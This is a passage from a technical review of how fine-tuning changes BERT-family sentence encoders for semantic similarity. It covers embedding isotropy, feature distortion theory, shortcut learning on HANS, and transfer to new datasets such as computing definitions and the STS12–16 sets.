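Rajaee and Pilehvar then made the spaces more isotropic by subtracting the mean from the vectors and removing the 12 directions with the most variation. In another version, they first grouped the vectors into 27 clusters and did the same within each cluster. They also tried removing the directions with the least variation out of the 768.

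| Treatment of the vectors | BERT, untuned | BERT, tuned | RoBERTa, untuned | RoBERTa, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.14 | 84.41 | 33.99 | 81.08 |
| Centred | 59.70 | 84.94 | 37.66 | 81.34 |
| 12 strongest directions removed | 69.20 | 82.14 | 65.99 | 79.71 |
| 700 weakest directions removed | – | 82.93 | – | 78.59 |
| 27 clusters, 12 strongest removed in each | 74.01 | 64.43 | 73.86 | 60.96 |

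The clustered version raises untuned BERT's score from 54 to 74 without any training on rated pairs. That is about two thirds of the gain from tuning, and for RoBERTa the share is about 85%. Much of the information needed to score STS-B must already be present in the pre-trained vectors, obscured by variation that has little to do with sentence meaning.

Removing each cluster's main directions lowers the tuned models' scores by 20 points. In the untuned models, it removes noise, because the clusters largely reflect token type and word frequency. Tuning breaks up that structure. Rajaee and Pilehvar's plots show that frequent and rare words no longer occupy separate regions, and the directions that now dominate each cluster hold information that the similarity score needs.

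### How many directions the score needs

Rajaee and Pilehvar's results fit a weaker claim better than their conclusion that tuned models "heavily rely on a few top directions". Removing the 12 strongest directions from the centred BERT model lowers its score of 84.94 by 2.8 points, and removing the 700 weakest lowers it by 2.0. On average, each strong direction accounts for about 80 times as much of the score as each weak one, which is what they noticed. But if the model relied heavily on the top 12, removing them should have brought the score most of the way back to that of the untuned model, and it stayed at 82. With RoBERTa, removing the 700 weakest directions does more harm than removing the 12 strongest.

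Both tests keep directions 13 to 68, because removing the weakest 700 leaves directions 1 to 68 and removing the strongest 12 leaves directions 13 to 768. The signal may sit mostly in those 56 directions, or in several places at once. Either way, most of what the top 12 carry is also available in other directions. Scoring the top 12 alone would show whether they are sufficient, which Rajaee and Pilehvar leave to future work.

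Rajaee and Pilehvar tested only on STS-B, so any link between their results and poor transfer is an inference. A model whose score depends on a few directions fitted to STS-B might fail on other text. Redundancy does not rule this out, because a signal stored many times can still be specific to one benchmark.

Cross-encoders seem to be even more redundant. Fukuhata and Kano set all but two of the 768 numbers in the tuned classification token's vector to zero before the output layer. They tried random pairs of positions and kept the pairs that did best on validation data. On the STS-B test set, the best pair reached a Pearson correlation of 86.1, against 88.8 for the whole vector. Good combinations were easy to find, as the best of only 75 random combinations of three positions scored 83.6. A cross-encoder has to produce only one score, so many of the numbers in its last vector can end up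 encoding that score, whereas a bi-encoder's vector must still place a sentence relative to every other sentence.

Single positions in the vector can also vary far more than the rest, a pattern that goes back to pre-training. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, call a position an outlier if its variance is at least five times the average. They tuned eight language models on five tasks with yes-or-no labels, such as deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, and found that outliers present before tuning remained outliers afterwards. They then tried to do each task using only a threshold on the position that varied most. Compared with the full model, accuracy fell by an average of 6.1% in ALBERT, 16.3% in BERT and 19.2% in RoBERTa.

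ALBERT therefore seems to store more of the answer in its most variable position than BERT does. BERT may store it in a different position. On one question-answering task, using a threshold on BERT's largest outlier alone lost over 22% of the accuracy, while using one on its fifth largest lost 0.56%. Rudman and colleagues did not test similarity scoring, where a threshold on one position would not be enough to rank pairs.

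Newer embedding models also produce redundant embeddings, though how redundant depends on the task. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) studies models that take an instruction along with the text. Keeping only the first 25% of the embedding dimensions reduces performance very slightly. For classification and clustering, keeping less than 0.5% is nearly enough. Embeddings for search and semantic similarity use more of the space and are more isotropic, as expected for tasks that require fine distinctions between many texts.

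### Alignment and uniformity

Isotropy describes all the vectors at once and ignores which sentences belong together. In 2020 Wang and Isola proposed a pair of measures that separate the two questions. Alignment is the average squared distance between the embeddings of texts that should match:

alignment = mean of ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*⁺)‖²

where *f*(*x*) is the embedding of a text *x*, scaled to length 1, and *x*⁺ is its partner. Uniformity measures how evenly the embeddings of random texts *x* and *y* spread out:

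uniformity = log of the mean of exp(−2‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖²)

Lower is better for both alignment and uniformity. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so positive pairs with a cosine of 0.9 have an alignment of 0.2. If all random pairs have a cosine of 0.8, the uniformity is −0.8, and if they are all at right angles, it is −4.

Gao and colleagues applied these measures to their contrastive models, counting STS-B pairs rated above 4 as matching. Untuned BERT has good alignment but poor uniformity because its vectors are all close together, whether or not the sentences match. Training on unlabelled sentences, using dropout to create two versions of each, spreads the vectors out and leaves alignment about the same. Training on NLI pairs improves alignment.

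When dropout is turned off, or both passes use the same random pattern, the two versions of a sentence are identical. The loss then cannot pull partners together, and training only pushes different sentences apart. In SimCSE's experiments, this improved uniformity but made alignment much worse. The STS-B development score was 71.1 without dropout and 43.6 with identical patterns, compared with 82.5 for the normal method.

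The contrastive loss spreads vectors out because of one of the two terms whose sum it approaches as the number of negatives grows. The first term falls as the cosine between partners rises. The second is an average over random sentences, and Gao and colleagues show that it is never smaller than the average cosine between sentences divided by the temperature, so lowering it tends to push the cosines down overall.

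The cosines between *m* sentences form an *m* by *m* table whose eigenvalues measure how much the sentence vectors vary along each of their main directions. The eigenvalues add up to *m*, because every sentence has a cosine of 1 with itself. If all the cosines are positive, as they mostly are in untuned BERT, the largest eigenvalue cannot exceed the sum of the whole table. Pushing the cosines down therefore lowers this limit and leaves more of the variation to the other directions. Squared error on STS-B ratings has no term that pushes cosines down in this way, although the pairs rated 0 have a similar effect.

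Neither alignment nor anisotropy means much alone. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) tests encoders on matching sentences from a Latin treatise to Bible verses. The encoder with the best alignment, 0.25, was also the most anisotropic, with an average cosine of 0.83 between random texts. An alignment of 0.25 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.875 between true matches, which is only slightly higher than the average for random texts. The paper also uses a better summary, the average cosine of true matches minus that of random pairs, divided by the spread of the random-pair cosines.

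A more even space does not guarantee a better encoder either. In the study by Mohr and colleagues, further training on synonyms and dictionary definitions cut the encoder's anisotropy from 0.126 to 0.012, while its effective rank, roughly the number of directions it makes real use of, stayed at 247. The right definition of a term appeared among the top ten results 65% of the time, up from 55%. A version that was trained without hard negatives and mixed the last four layers did just as well, yet its anisotropy was 0.166, higher than before training.

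The original encoder did better than the retrained one on a different test, matching noun phrases with paraphrases. It found the right phrase in its top ten 70% of the time, compared with 66% for the retrained encoder. The retrained encoder was better on phrases like "red car" but much worse on phrases like "electric car", where the reader has to supply the relation between the two words.

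## Why the change may not reach unfamiliar text

Fine-tuning on a few thousand sentence pairs can greatly change how an encoder handles sentences like those pairs but have much less effect on other text. Researchers have offered three explanations. The first is feature distortion, in which training changes the vectors of familiar inputs, barely changes those of unfamiliar inputs, and fits the output layer only to the familiar ones. The second is that the model learns a shortcut, such as counting the words two sentences share, which works on the benchmark but fails elsewhere. The third is chance, since many solutions score equally well on the benchmark and small random differences in training determine which one a run reaches. Most of the evidence comes from image recognition and natural language inference rather than similarity scoring.

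### Feature distortion in two dimensions

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed a network simple enough for exact proofs. For an input vector *x*, the network computes features *Bx*, which represent the encoder's output vector, and then a score *v*·*Bx*. Pre-training has already set the matrix *B*. The vector *v*, called the head, is the new output layer and starts with random or zero values.

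For training inputs *xᵢ* with correct scores *yᵢ*, the loss is the sum of the squared errors. Its gradient with respect to *B* is

Σ 2(*v*·*Bxᵢ* − *yᵢ*) *v* *xᵢ*ᵀ

Every term ends in a training input. If a new input *u* is at right angles to all of them, each *xᵢ*ᵀ*u* is zero, so no training step changes *Bu*. Features change only for inputs that lie at least partly in the span of the training inputs, which is the set of all sums of their multiples.

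Unchanged features would do no harm if the head stayed the same too, but fine-tuning trains both at once. Suppose each input has two numbers, and the correct score is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Suppose also that pre-training has given the model's one feature exactly the right weights, *b* = (0.6, 0.8). The head is a single number *v* that starts at 0. The only training input is (1, 0), with a correct score of 0.6.

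Training only the head is enough to score the new input (0, 1) correctly. The score for the training input is 0.6*v*, so training raises *v* to 1, and the new input then gets 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

Full fine-tuning changes *v* and *b*₁ together, while *b*₂ stays at 0.8 because the training input has a zero in that position. The current error is *e* = *vb*₁ − 0.6. With very small steps, *v* changes at the rate −2*eb*₁ and *b*₁ at the rate −2*ev*. Both *v*² and *b*₁² therefore change at the rate −4*evb*₁, so *v*² − *b*₁² stays at its starting value, 0 − 0.36 = −0.36. Training stops when *vb*₁ = 0.6. Substituting *v* = 0.6/*b*₁ into *v*² − *b*₁² = −0.36 gives *b*₁⁴ − 0.36*b*₁² − 0.36 = 0, so *b*₁ ≈ 0.898 and *v* ≈ 0.668.

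| | *v* | *b*₁ | *b*₂ | Score for (1, 0), truth 0.60 | Score for (0, 1), truth 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Head only | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Head and features | 0.668 | 0.898 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

Both methods fit the training input perfectly. But in full fine-tuning, the feature grew along the first direction, so the head *v* had to reach only 0.668 to fit that input. This is too small for the second direction, where the feature did not grow. Stopping early would not help, because *v* rises steadily from 0 to 0.668 and the score for (0, 1) never exceeds 0.53.

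Full fine-tuning does this harm only when the starting features are good. If pre-training had left the second weight at −0.8, training only the head would give (0, 1) a score of −0.80. Full fine-tuning would give −0.53, which is also wrong but closer to the correct score.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for networks with many inputs and *k* features. At every moment of fine-tuning, the square root of the average squared error on new data is at least

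√σ · ( (cos θ / √*k*) · min(φ, φ²/‖*w*‖) / (1 + ‖*w*‖)² − ε )

*w* holds the true weights, and σ measures how much the new data vary in the direction where they vary least. The term cos θ grows with how far the pre-trained features extend into directions the training data miss, φ grows with how far the head starts from its correct value, and ε grows with how bad the pre-trained features are. In the example, with new data that vary equally in all directions, σ, φ and ‖*w*‖ are 1, cos θ is 0.8 and ε is 0. The bound is 0.2, and the actual value is about 0.27. The theorem formally requires a third input number, but it can be one that has no effect. When ε is large, the bound drops below zero and guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing when φ is 0, which is why some people train the head alone before they tune the whole network.

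### Image classifiers, and BERT on Wikipedia

Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with head-only training on pre-trained image networks, using ten test sets that differed from the training images. In one case, the networks learned the category "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and were tested on brown bears and polar bears. On average, full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like the training ones (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate on the ten new sets (59.3% against 66.2%).

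Head-only training was more accurate than fine-tuning on eight of the ten new sets. It was less accurate on the two whose makers had tried to reproduce the original dataset as closely as possible, as the theory predicts for small shifts. Much of the average gap comes from three sets, on which head-only training led by 18 to 24 points. On the other seven, its average lead was just over 1 point. Even when the stopping point and learning rate were chosen by accuracy on the new data, which nobody could do in practice, fine-tuning reached 61.3% and head-only training 67.1%.

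They also checked whether the features moved as the theory predicts. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar examples by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar examples by 0.0167. The familiar features moved farther, as predicted, but the unfamiliar ones moved nearly 90% as far, whereas in the theory features outside the span of the training data do not move at all. Real images of bears have a lot in common, so no test image lies entirely outside what the training data cover.

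Merchant and colleagues found a similar pattern in BERT. They used RSA to compare the MNLI-tuned model with the original on held-out MNLI pairs and on Wikipedia sentences, and did the same for the model tuned on SQuAD questions. Both models' upper layers had changed far more on text from the dataset they were tuned on than on Wikipedia. Since MNLI inputs are pairs and the Wikipedia inputs were single sentences, they repeated the test with one text from each pair and saw similar trends. Using the actual training examples instead of held-out ones made no significant difference, so the size of the change depended on which dataset a text came from, not on whether the model had trained on that text.

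RSA measures how much the vectors changed, so it can't show whether the change helped, hurt or made no difference on Wikipedia text. Wikipedia is also an unusual example of unfamiliar text, because BERT's original training included it. Clinical notes or legal contracts would be unfamiliar to both the original and the tuned model.

### How well the theory fits a similarity model

The theory assumes that the encoder has a trained head on top and that its starting features are good. A cross-encoder tuned on STS-B meets the first condition because it has a new output layer with random starting weights. A bi-encoder trained with squared error on the cosine has no head, so nothing in it corresponds to *v*.

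The part of the argument about the span still holds. If a linear bi-encoder scores two inputs *x* and *y* by *Bx*·*By*, and *r* is the target, the gradient for one pair is

2(*Bx*·*By* − *r*)(*Bx* *y*ᵀ + *By* *x*ᵀ)

Both terms end in a training input, and dividing by the lengths to get a cosine adds more terms of the same kind. Directions that the training pairs do not cover therefore stay as they were, but scores can still get worse because the cosine combines these directions with ones that did change. Suppose two new sentences have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. If tuning doubles the first number for all inputs and leaves the second alone, the vectors become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the cosine rises to 0.6. The sentences still differ by the same amount in the second number, but that difference now has less effect on the cosine. Whether this happens on a large scale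 in a real bi-encoder is an open question. Kumar and colleagues' experiments were on classifiers and do not address it.

BERT is not linear, so "span" is only an analogy for most of the network, but it applies almost exactly to the vocabulary table. A token that never occurs in the training pairs receives no gradient in its row, so it keeps its pre-trained vector while the layers above it change, apart from slight shrinkage where weight decay is applied to every weight. Abe and colleagues found that most pairs in their translation and web search collections contain words that do not appear in STS-B.

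It is harder to tell whether the starting features are good. Fukuhata and Kano found, using a frozen cross-encoder, that the untuned classification token is close to useless for scoring similarity. Kumar and colleagues tested poor starting features using a weaker pre-trained image network. Full fine-tuning did better than head-only training on both familiar images (96% against 92%) and unfamiliar ones (71% against 66%). Untuned BERT looks more like this weaker network than like the good features in the theorem, at least when its raw output is used for similarity. On that evidence, tuning should help on new text too, though less than on the benchmark.

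An experiment by González-Márquez and colleagues supports this reading. They wanted to separate learning to represent whole sentences, which any text can teach, from adapting to one subject. They trained an encoder on Reddit posts and tested it on abstracts from a machine learning conference. Accuracy in predicting an abstract's topic from its nearest neighbours rose by 14.7 percentage points. Because the two domains are so different, they attribute most of the rise to learning to represent whole sentences. Training on abstracts had raised accuracy by about 21 points, so unrelated text produced roughly two thirds of that gain. Feature distortion could account for the remaining third.

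### Tests of the theory on text

Kumar and colleagues worked with images, and later studies have looked for the same effect in text. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the theory to classifiers with an arbitrary network underneath, by treating training as one small step from the pre-trained weights. When the features are linear, the change in the features of any input *x* is

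η Σ (*x*·*xᵢ*) *V*ᵀδᵢ

where η is the learning rate, *V* the head's starting weights, and δᵢ the gap between the correct label of training example *i* and the model's predicted probabilities. Inputs at right angles to all the training data do not change, as before, and other inputs change in proportion to their overlap with the training examples. This graded version suits sentences better than a strict division into inside and outside, because almost any two English sentences overlap a little.

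The formula also includes the head's weights, which Tomihari and Sato measured in RoBERTa-base. On RTE, a small inference dataset, the size of the head was 0.776 at the start and 0.784 after ordinary fine-tuning, but 31 after training the head alone. Because the head stays near its random starting size during ordinary fine-tuning, it cannot contribute much to what the model learns, so the training must work largely by changing the encoder's features to suit a nearly arbitrary output layer. Tomihari and Sato's derivation covers a single pass over the data and may not describe longer training.

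In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tuned RoBERTa-base on classification tasks and tested whether its vectors could still be used to detect texts unlike the training data. Their detector measures how far a text's vector lies from the nearest class in the training data. A score of 100 means it always ranks familiar texts as more familiar than unfamiliar ones, and 50 is no better than guessing. Tuning lowered the score from 93.3 to 72.3 when the new texts belonged to the same task but came from another source, such as long film reviews after training on short ones. But it raised the score from 74.2 to 88.5 when the new texts belonged to classes missing from the training data.

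To find out what the tuned vectors had lost, Chen and colleagues trained probes for two properties unrelated to sentiment, sentence length and whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As tuning on short film reviews went on, accuracy on the reviews rose while both probes got worse. This seems to conflict with Merchant and colleagues' finding that tuning leaves linguistic information nearly intact. However, Merchant and colleagues probed the vectors of individual tokens, while Chen and colleagues probed the single vector for the whole sentence, which is closer to what a similarity score uses.

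After tuning, the long reviews were almost indistinguishable from the short ones, which also differs from pure feature distortion. If unfamiliar texts had kept their old vectors while the familiar ones moved away, the unfamiliar texts should have become easier to detect. Tuning moved both kinds of review in the same directions, presumably because positive reviews of either length use similar language, and removed the information that distinguished the two sources. Chen and colleagues measured detection, not accuracy, so we cannot tell from their numbers whether the model classified the long reviews worse.

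The more recent *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) makes a comparison closer to the one in the theorem. It tests detectors of machine-written text on the output of language models that were not used in training. A fully tuned detector, trained on about 30,000 samples, was nearly perfect on familiar text but scored 0.831 on this unfamiliar output, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier on the frozen, untuned encoder scored 0.893 on the unfamiliar output with about 25 labelled examples per class, and 0.929 with 50. The signal that transferred was already in the encoder before tuning and was roughly how typical a text is for it. The part that tuning added was close to useless on new generators. This task suits a frozen encoder better than similarity scoring does, since typicality is more or less what masked-word training measures.

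### Shortcuts

A model can also transfer badly because it has thoroughly learned the wrong thing. The best-studied case is reliance on word overlap. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) defines overlap as the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number of different words in the shorter one. "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor" have an overlap of 1, because the longer sentence contains all four different words of the shorter one, although the money moves in opposite directions. "A physician received money from the performer" means the same as the first sentence, but their overlap is only 1/6. A model that scored similarity by overlap would wrongly rank the first pair above the second.

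Word overlap is a good cue on ordinary data, since sentences that share most of their words usually mean nearly the same thing. The loss therefore falls whether a model learns who did what to whom or only learns to notice shared words, and testing on data from the same source cannot show which it has learned.

HANS is a set of English sentence pairs built to separate them. In every pair, the second sentence uses only words from the first, and in half of the pairs it does not follow from the first. The pairs target three shortcuts. A model may wrongly predict entailment because the words overlap, because the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first ("The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced"), or because it is a complete clause in the first ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept").

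McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tuned BERT-base on MNLI and tested it on HANS. When the shortcut led to the right answer, the models were right 96% to 99% of the time on average. When it led to the wrong answer, they were right 28% of the time for shortcuts based on word overlap, 5% for those based on unbroken stretches of words and 13% for those based on clauses, all below the 50% expected from guessing.

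Bi-encoders do no better in *Generalization in NLI* (2021), which tests a BERT-base bi-encoder with a classifier on top, much like the NLI stage of Sentence-BERT. It reached 76.5% on MNLI and 51.3% on HANS overall, where chance is 50%. A cross-encoder of the same size, trained with the same program, averaged 84% and 69%. One would expect a bi-encoder to have more trouble with swapped roles because it encodes the sentences separately, but part of the difference may come from its weaker MNLI score.

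Model size and training time also matter. In the same experiments, the four BERT models smaller than BERT-base stayed between 50% and 52% on HANS, while BERT-large reached 78%. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that tuning BERT-base for more than ten passes over MNLI, instead of the usual three, significantly improves its HANS score. Three passes are enough for good benchmark accuracy, so a researcher may stop training while the model still relies on the shortcut.

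Shortcuts need not involve word overlap. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports a test for gender associations in 100 BERT-large models tuned on STS-B. For each of a list of professions, the researchers had every model compare a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and took the difference between the two scores. The difference should be about zero if a model has no gender association for the profession. They then correlated the differences with the share of women in each profession in US labour statistics, and found a positive correlation for all 100 models. The models tended to score "nurse" as closer to "woman" and "mechanic" as closer to "man". This association doesn't raise a model's score on STS-B, and it could lower the score on job descriptions or clinical notes.

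### Runs that tie on the benchmark

The researchers pre-trained BERT-large five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, so those 100 models shared an architecture and training data and differed only in random choices. Their STS-B scores all lay between 87 and 90, but their gender correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The two measures were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.21. A model can therefore learn to score similarity well without learning a strong gender association.

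McCoy and colleagues had found the same kind of spread on HANS. They too tuned 100 models, this time from one set of pre-trained BERT weights, so that the runs differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. On held-out MNLI pairs the models were nearly interchangeable, and any two of them gave the same label to 93% of the examples on average. On the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, they differed enormously:

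| Test pairs | Worst run | Best run | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out MNLI pairs | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause ("The actors called the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 4% | 1% |

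Chance does not explain the results on the passive pairs. No run got more than 4% of them right, so all the models had learned the same wrong rule here. For the other kinds of pairs, McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that are equally good on the training data, and that the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one a run reaches. MNLI evidently contains too few pairs with high overlap and no entailment to make one low point clearly better than the others.

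Feature distortion is one way such small random differences could have large effects. If the encoder's features move to suit an output layer whose weights start at random values and hardly grow, as Tomihari and Sato saw in RoBERTa, then different starting weights would move the features in a different direction. McCoy and colleagues did not vary the output layer's starting weights and the order of examples separately, so their data cannot confirm this.

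Researchers have looked for signs that would identify the good runs without a special test set. One old idea is that a network generalises better if its loss has low sharpness, meaning that it stays low when the weights change slightly. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested this on McCoy and colleagues' BERT models and found that no measure of sharpness predicted how well they did on HANS. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) had more success by comparing models with each other. It places two models in the same cluster if the loss rises little along the straight line between their weights. Models tuned on MNLI fell into separate clusters. Those in one cluster relied on word overlap, while those in another did better on the HANS pairs where overlap misleads.

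The same study repeated the analysis on a task closer to similarity, deciding whether two questions from Quora are duplicates. There, cluster membership strongly predicted scores on PAWS, a set of pairs with high word overlap, only some of which are paraphrases. The method still needs a special test set to identify the good cluster.

Chance matters much less when the new text differs from the old mainly in topic or genre. The Underspecification study also tuned its BERT-large models on MNLI, and their accuracy ranged from 83.4% to 84.4% on familiar genres and from 83.8% to 84.7% on genres absent from the training set. The spread is large when a test focuses on a kind of sentence pair that was rare in training, as HANS does. A run that does well on one such test is not especially likely to do well on another, since the correlations between HANS and the other stress tests were at most about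 0.2 in either direction. Choosing the run with the best MNLI accuracy is little help either, since its rank correlation with HANS accuracy was 0.07.

Details of the training program can matter as much as the random seed. In *Generalization in NLI*, BERT-base averaged 54% on HANS with one training program and 69% with another, while its MNLI accuracy was 84% with both. McCoy and colleagues' runs had a standard deviation of 12 points on the misleading word-overlap pairs, so two runs of the same recipe typically differ by about 17 points. A 10-point gap between one BERT run and one ALBERT run on this kind of test is therefore not evidence of a difference between the architectures.

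## Scores on sentence pairs unlike the benchmark

Most of the evidence on distortion and shortcuts comes from classifiers. Similarity scoring allows a more direct test, which is to recompute a tuned encoder's correlation on rated sentence pairs from another source. Published drops range from zero to nearly 70 points. Few of the studies also tested the encoder before tuning, so it is often hard to say how much of a drop is due to tuning.

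### Fifty pairs of definitions

Chandrasekaran and Mago wanted sentences harder than those in STS-B and SICK. They chose 18 computing terms, such as algorithm, firewall and computer virus, and copied one-sentence definitions of each from Wikipedia, Simple English Wikipedia and the Merriam-Webster dictionary. They combined the resulting 52 sentences into 50 pairs, some with two definitions of the same term and others with definitions of two different terms.

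Fifteen people rated each pair from 0 to 5. Five were master's students in computer science and ten were online workers. Chandrasekaran and Mago asked for workers with a graduate education but could not check this, so they discarded any worker whose ratings contradicted the topics of the pairs more than 80% of the time. Each pair's final rating is the average of the fifteen. The lowest is 0.13, for definitions of cloud computing and a virus, and the highest is 4.33, for two definitions of a virus.

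To show that the sentences are harder, they used readability formulas, which estimate the school grade a reader needs. One of them, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"A woman is playing the guitar" has 6 words and 9 syllables, which gives a reading grade of 4.4. "A data point that differs significantly from other observations", from the new set, has 9 words and 19 syllables, which gives 12.8. Averaged over several formulas, the STS-B sentences suit a sixth-grader, the SICK sentences a fourth-grader and the new set's definitions a twelfth-grader. These formulas only measure the length of words and sentences, so they are a weak guide to how hard an idea is.

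Chandrasekaran and Mago tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, set up as bi-encoders with mean pooling. They tuned one version of each on NLI data and another on NLI data followed by STS-B. For comparison they averaged the word vectors of word2vec and GloVe, two older methods that give a word the same vector in every sentence. These are the Spearman scores:

| Encoder | STS-B, tuned on both | SICK, tuned on both | Definitions, tuned on both | Definitions, tuned on NLI only |
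|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 85.04 | 78.43 | 64.02 | 47.73 |
| BERT-large | 85.25 | 78.48 | 60.48 | 54.47 |
| RoBERTa-base | 85.26 | 77.43 | 46.46 | 39.48 |
| RoBERTa-large | 86.42 | 78.40 | 66.78 | 46.36 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 90.73 | 81.52 | 66.97 | 57.68 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 90.22 | 80.03 | 67.54 | 41.33 |

The models tuned on both datasets score 20 to 39 points lower on the definitions than on STS-B. The paper's abstract gives a smaller drop of 10–20%, which is closer to the drop from SICK.

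Chandrasekaran and Mago conclude that complex sentences hurt the models' performance. They add that encoders tuned for similarity "do not perform as effectively" on the definitions, and attribute this to the tuning data. But the last two columns of the table show that adding STS-B raised all six encoders' scores on the definitions, by 6 to 26 points and by 14 on average, compared with an average gain of only about 9 on STS-B itself. What the encoders learned from captions, headlines and forum posts also helped them compare definitions. The table therefore shows a gap between the benchmark and the new pairs, but no sign that tuning on STS-B did harm.

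The effect of NLI tuning is harder to judge. Four of the six encoders tuned only on NLI data score below averaged GloVe vectors, which reach 50.14 on the definitions. But Chandrasekaran and Mago did not test the untuned encoders, so these scores don't show that NLI tuning made them worse. The comparison also depends on the measure, since only RoBERTa-base scores below GloVe on Pearson correlation.

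### How much fifty pairs can settle

A correlation computed from 50 pairs is imprecise. The usual way to see how imprecise is Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation *r* into

*z* = ½ log((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

With *n* pairs, the error in *z* is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 3). BERT-base's 0.64 becomes a *z* of 0.758, and with 50 pairs the standard deviation is 1/√47, or 0.146. The 95% interval for *z* is 0.758 ± 0.286, or 0.472 to 1.044, which converts back to correlations of 0.44 to 0.78. The interval for a Spearman correlation is slightly wider.

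The same calculation for a score of 0.85 on STS-B's 1,379 test pairs gives a range of 0.83 to 0.86. BERT-base's drop is therefore real, but it could be anywhere from about 7 to about 40 points.

Comparisons between encoders are less certain. All six had the same tuning data, yet their scores on the definitions run from 46.46 to 67.54. The intervals for the lowest score (0.21 to 0.66) and the highest (0.49 to 0.80) overlap. A direct test of the differences would be more sensitive than comparing intervals, because every encoder scored the same 50 pairs, but the paper doesn't report one. It also gives only one result per encoder, and two runs of the same recipe can differ on unfamiliar text. The gain from adding STS-B is better supported because it appears for all six encoders and on both correlation measures, although the six results aren't independent, since they come from the same small test.

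Going by the definitions, 34 of the 50 pairs describe the same term and 16 describe different terms. The published ratings separate the two groups almost perfectly. No different-term pair is rated above 2.40, and only one same-term pair is rated below that. A model that always recognised when two definitions describe the same term, but ordered the pairs at random within each group, would have an average Spearman score of about 65, almost exactly what BERT-base gets. So BERT-base may only be separating same-term pairs from different-term pairs, or it may be moderately good at both that and ranking pairs within each group.

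The cause of the drop is also unclear because several things changed at once. The topic is technical, the words are longer, and most of the sentences are phrases without a main verb. The spread of ratings is different too, with an average of 2.70 and no pair close to a 5.

Long sentences from a dictionary are evidently not enough to cause a drop, which leaves the technical subject and the choice of pairs as possible explanations. In *Compositionality and Sentence Meaning*, Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki (2025) tested encoders on STSS-131, 131 pairs whose sentences also come from dictionary definitions and are 10 to 20 words long. Every sentence encoder they tried scored higher there than on STS-B. One based on MPNet reached 93.9, against 83.6 on STS-B. Even averaged word vectors reached 87.1.

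To test the effect of subject matter, Chandrasekaran and Mago continued training the word2vec and GloVe vectors on 4 million tokens of Wikipedia text about computer science. On the definitions, Pearson correlation rose by about 4 points for both, while Spearman fell by 2 points for word2vec and by 8 for GloVe. These mixed results don't settle whether unfamiliar words were the problem.

Unlike the BERT-base row, the two ALBERT rows may not be bi-encoder results. ALBERT-xxlarge's Pearson score on STS-B is 92.58, while the BERT and RoBERTa models in the same table score between 84 and 86. The paper also cites ALBERT's published score of 92.5, which came from a cross-encoder, and Choi and colleagues found that ALBERT did worse than BERT as a bi-encoder. If the ALBERT figures come from cross-encoders, or from a mixture of the two set-ups, their lead over BERT doesn't show how well ALBERT embeds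 sentences.

### Why STS12 to STS16 are not new data

Papers on sentence embeddings often report scores on STS12 to STS16, five other test sets from the yearly SemEval contests. These sets are a poor test of transfer for a model tuned on STS-B, because STS-B is a selection from the same contests and the model has already seen many of the pairs.

The overlap is easy to work out. Chandrasekaran and Mago list the files in each year's contest, and Rep and Čeperić (2023), in *Boosting the Performance of Transformer Architectures for Semantic Textual Similarity*, list which files went into which part of STS-B. Together the lists give these counts:

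| Test set | Pairs | Also in STS-B | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 5,250 | 3,000 | 57% |
| STS13 | 2,250 | 750 | 33% |
| STS14 | 3,750 | 2,250 | 60% |
| STS15 | 3,000 | 1,875 | 63% |
| STS16 | 1,186 | 503 | 42% |

The training split contains about two thirds of the pairs that STS-B took from these years. It has all 750 pairs from the two smaller 2014 files (one of forum posts and one of news), four fifths of the headline pairs and two thirds of the image caption pairs. If STS-B drew evenly from each year, about half of STS14 is training data. The share will differ in evaluations that use only some of a year's files.

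Test pairs repeated from the training data are easy for a fine-tuned model to score well on. Rep and Čeperić tuned BERT-base as a cross-encoder for up to ten passes over the training pairs. It scored 99.5 on those pairs and 85.6 on the test pairs.

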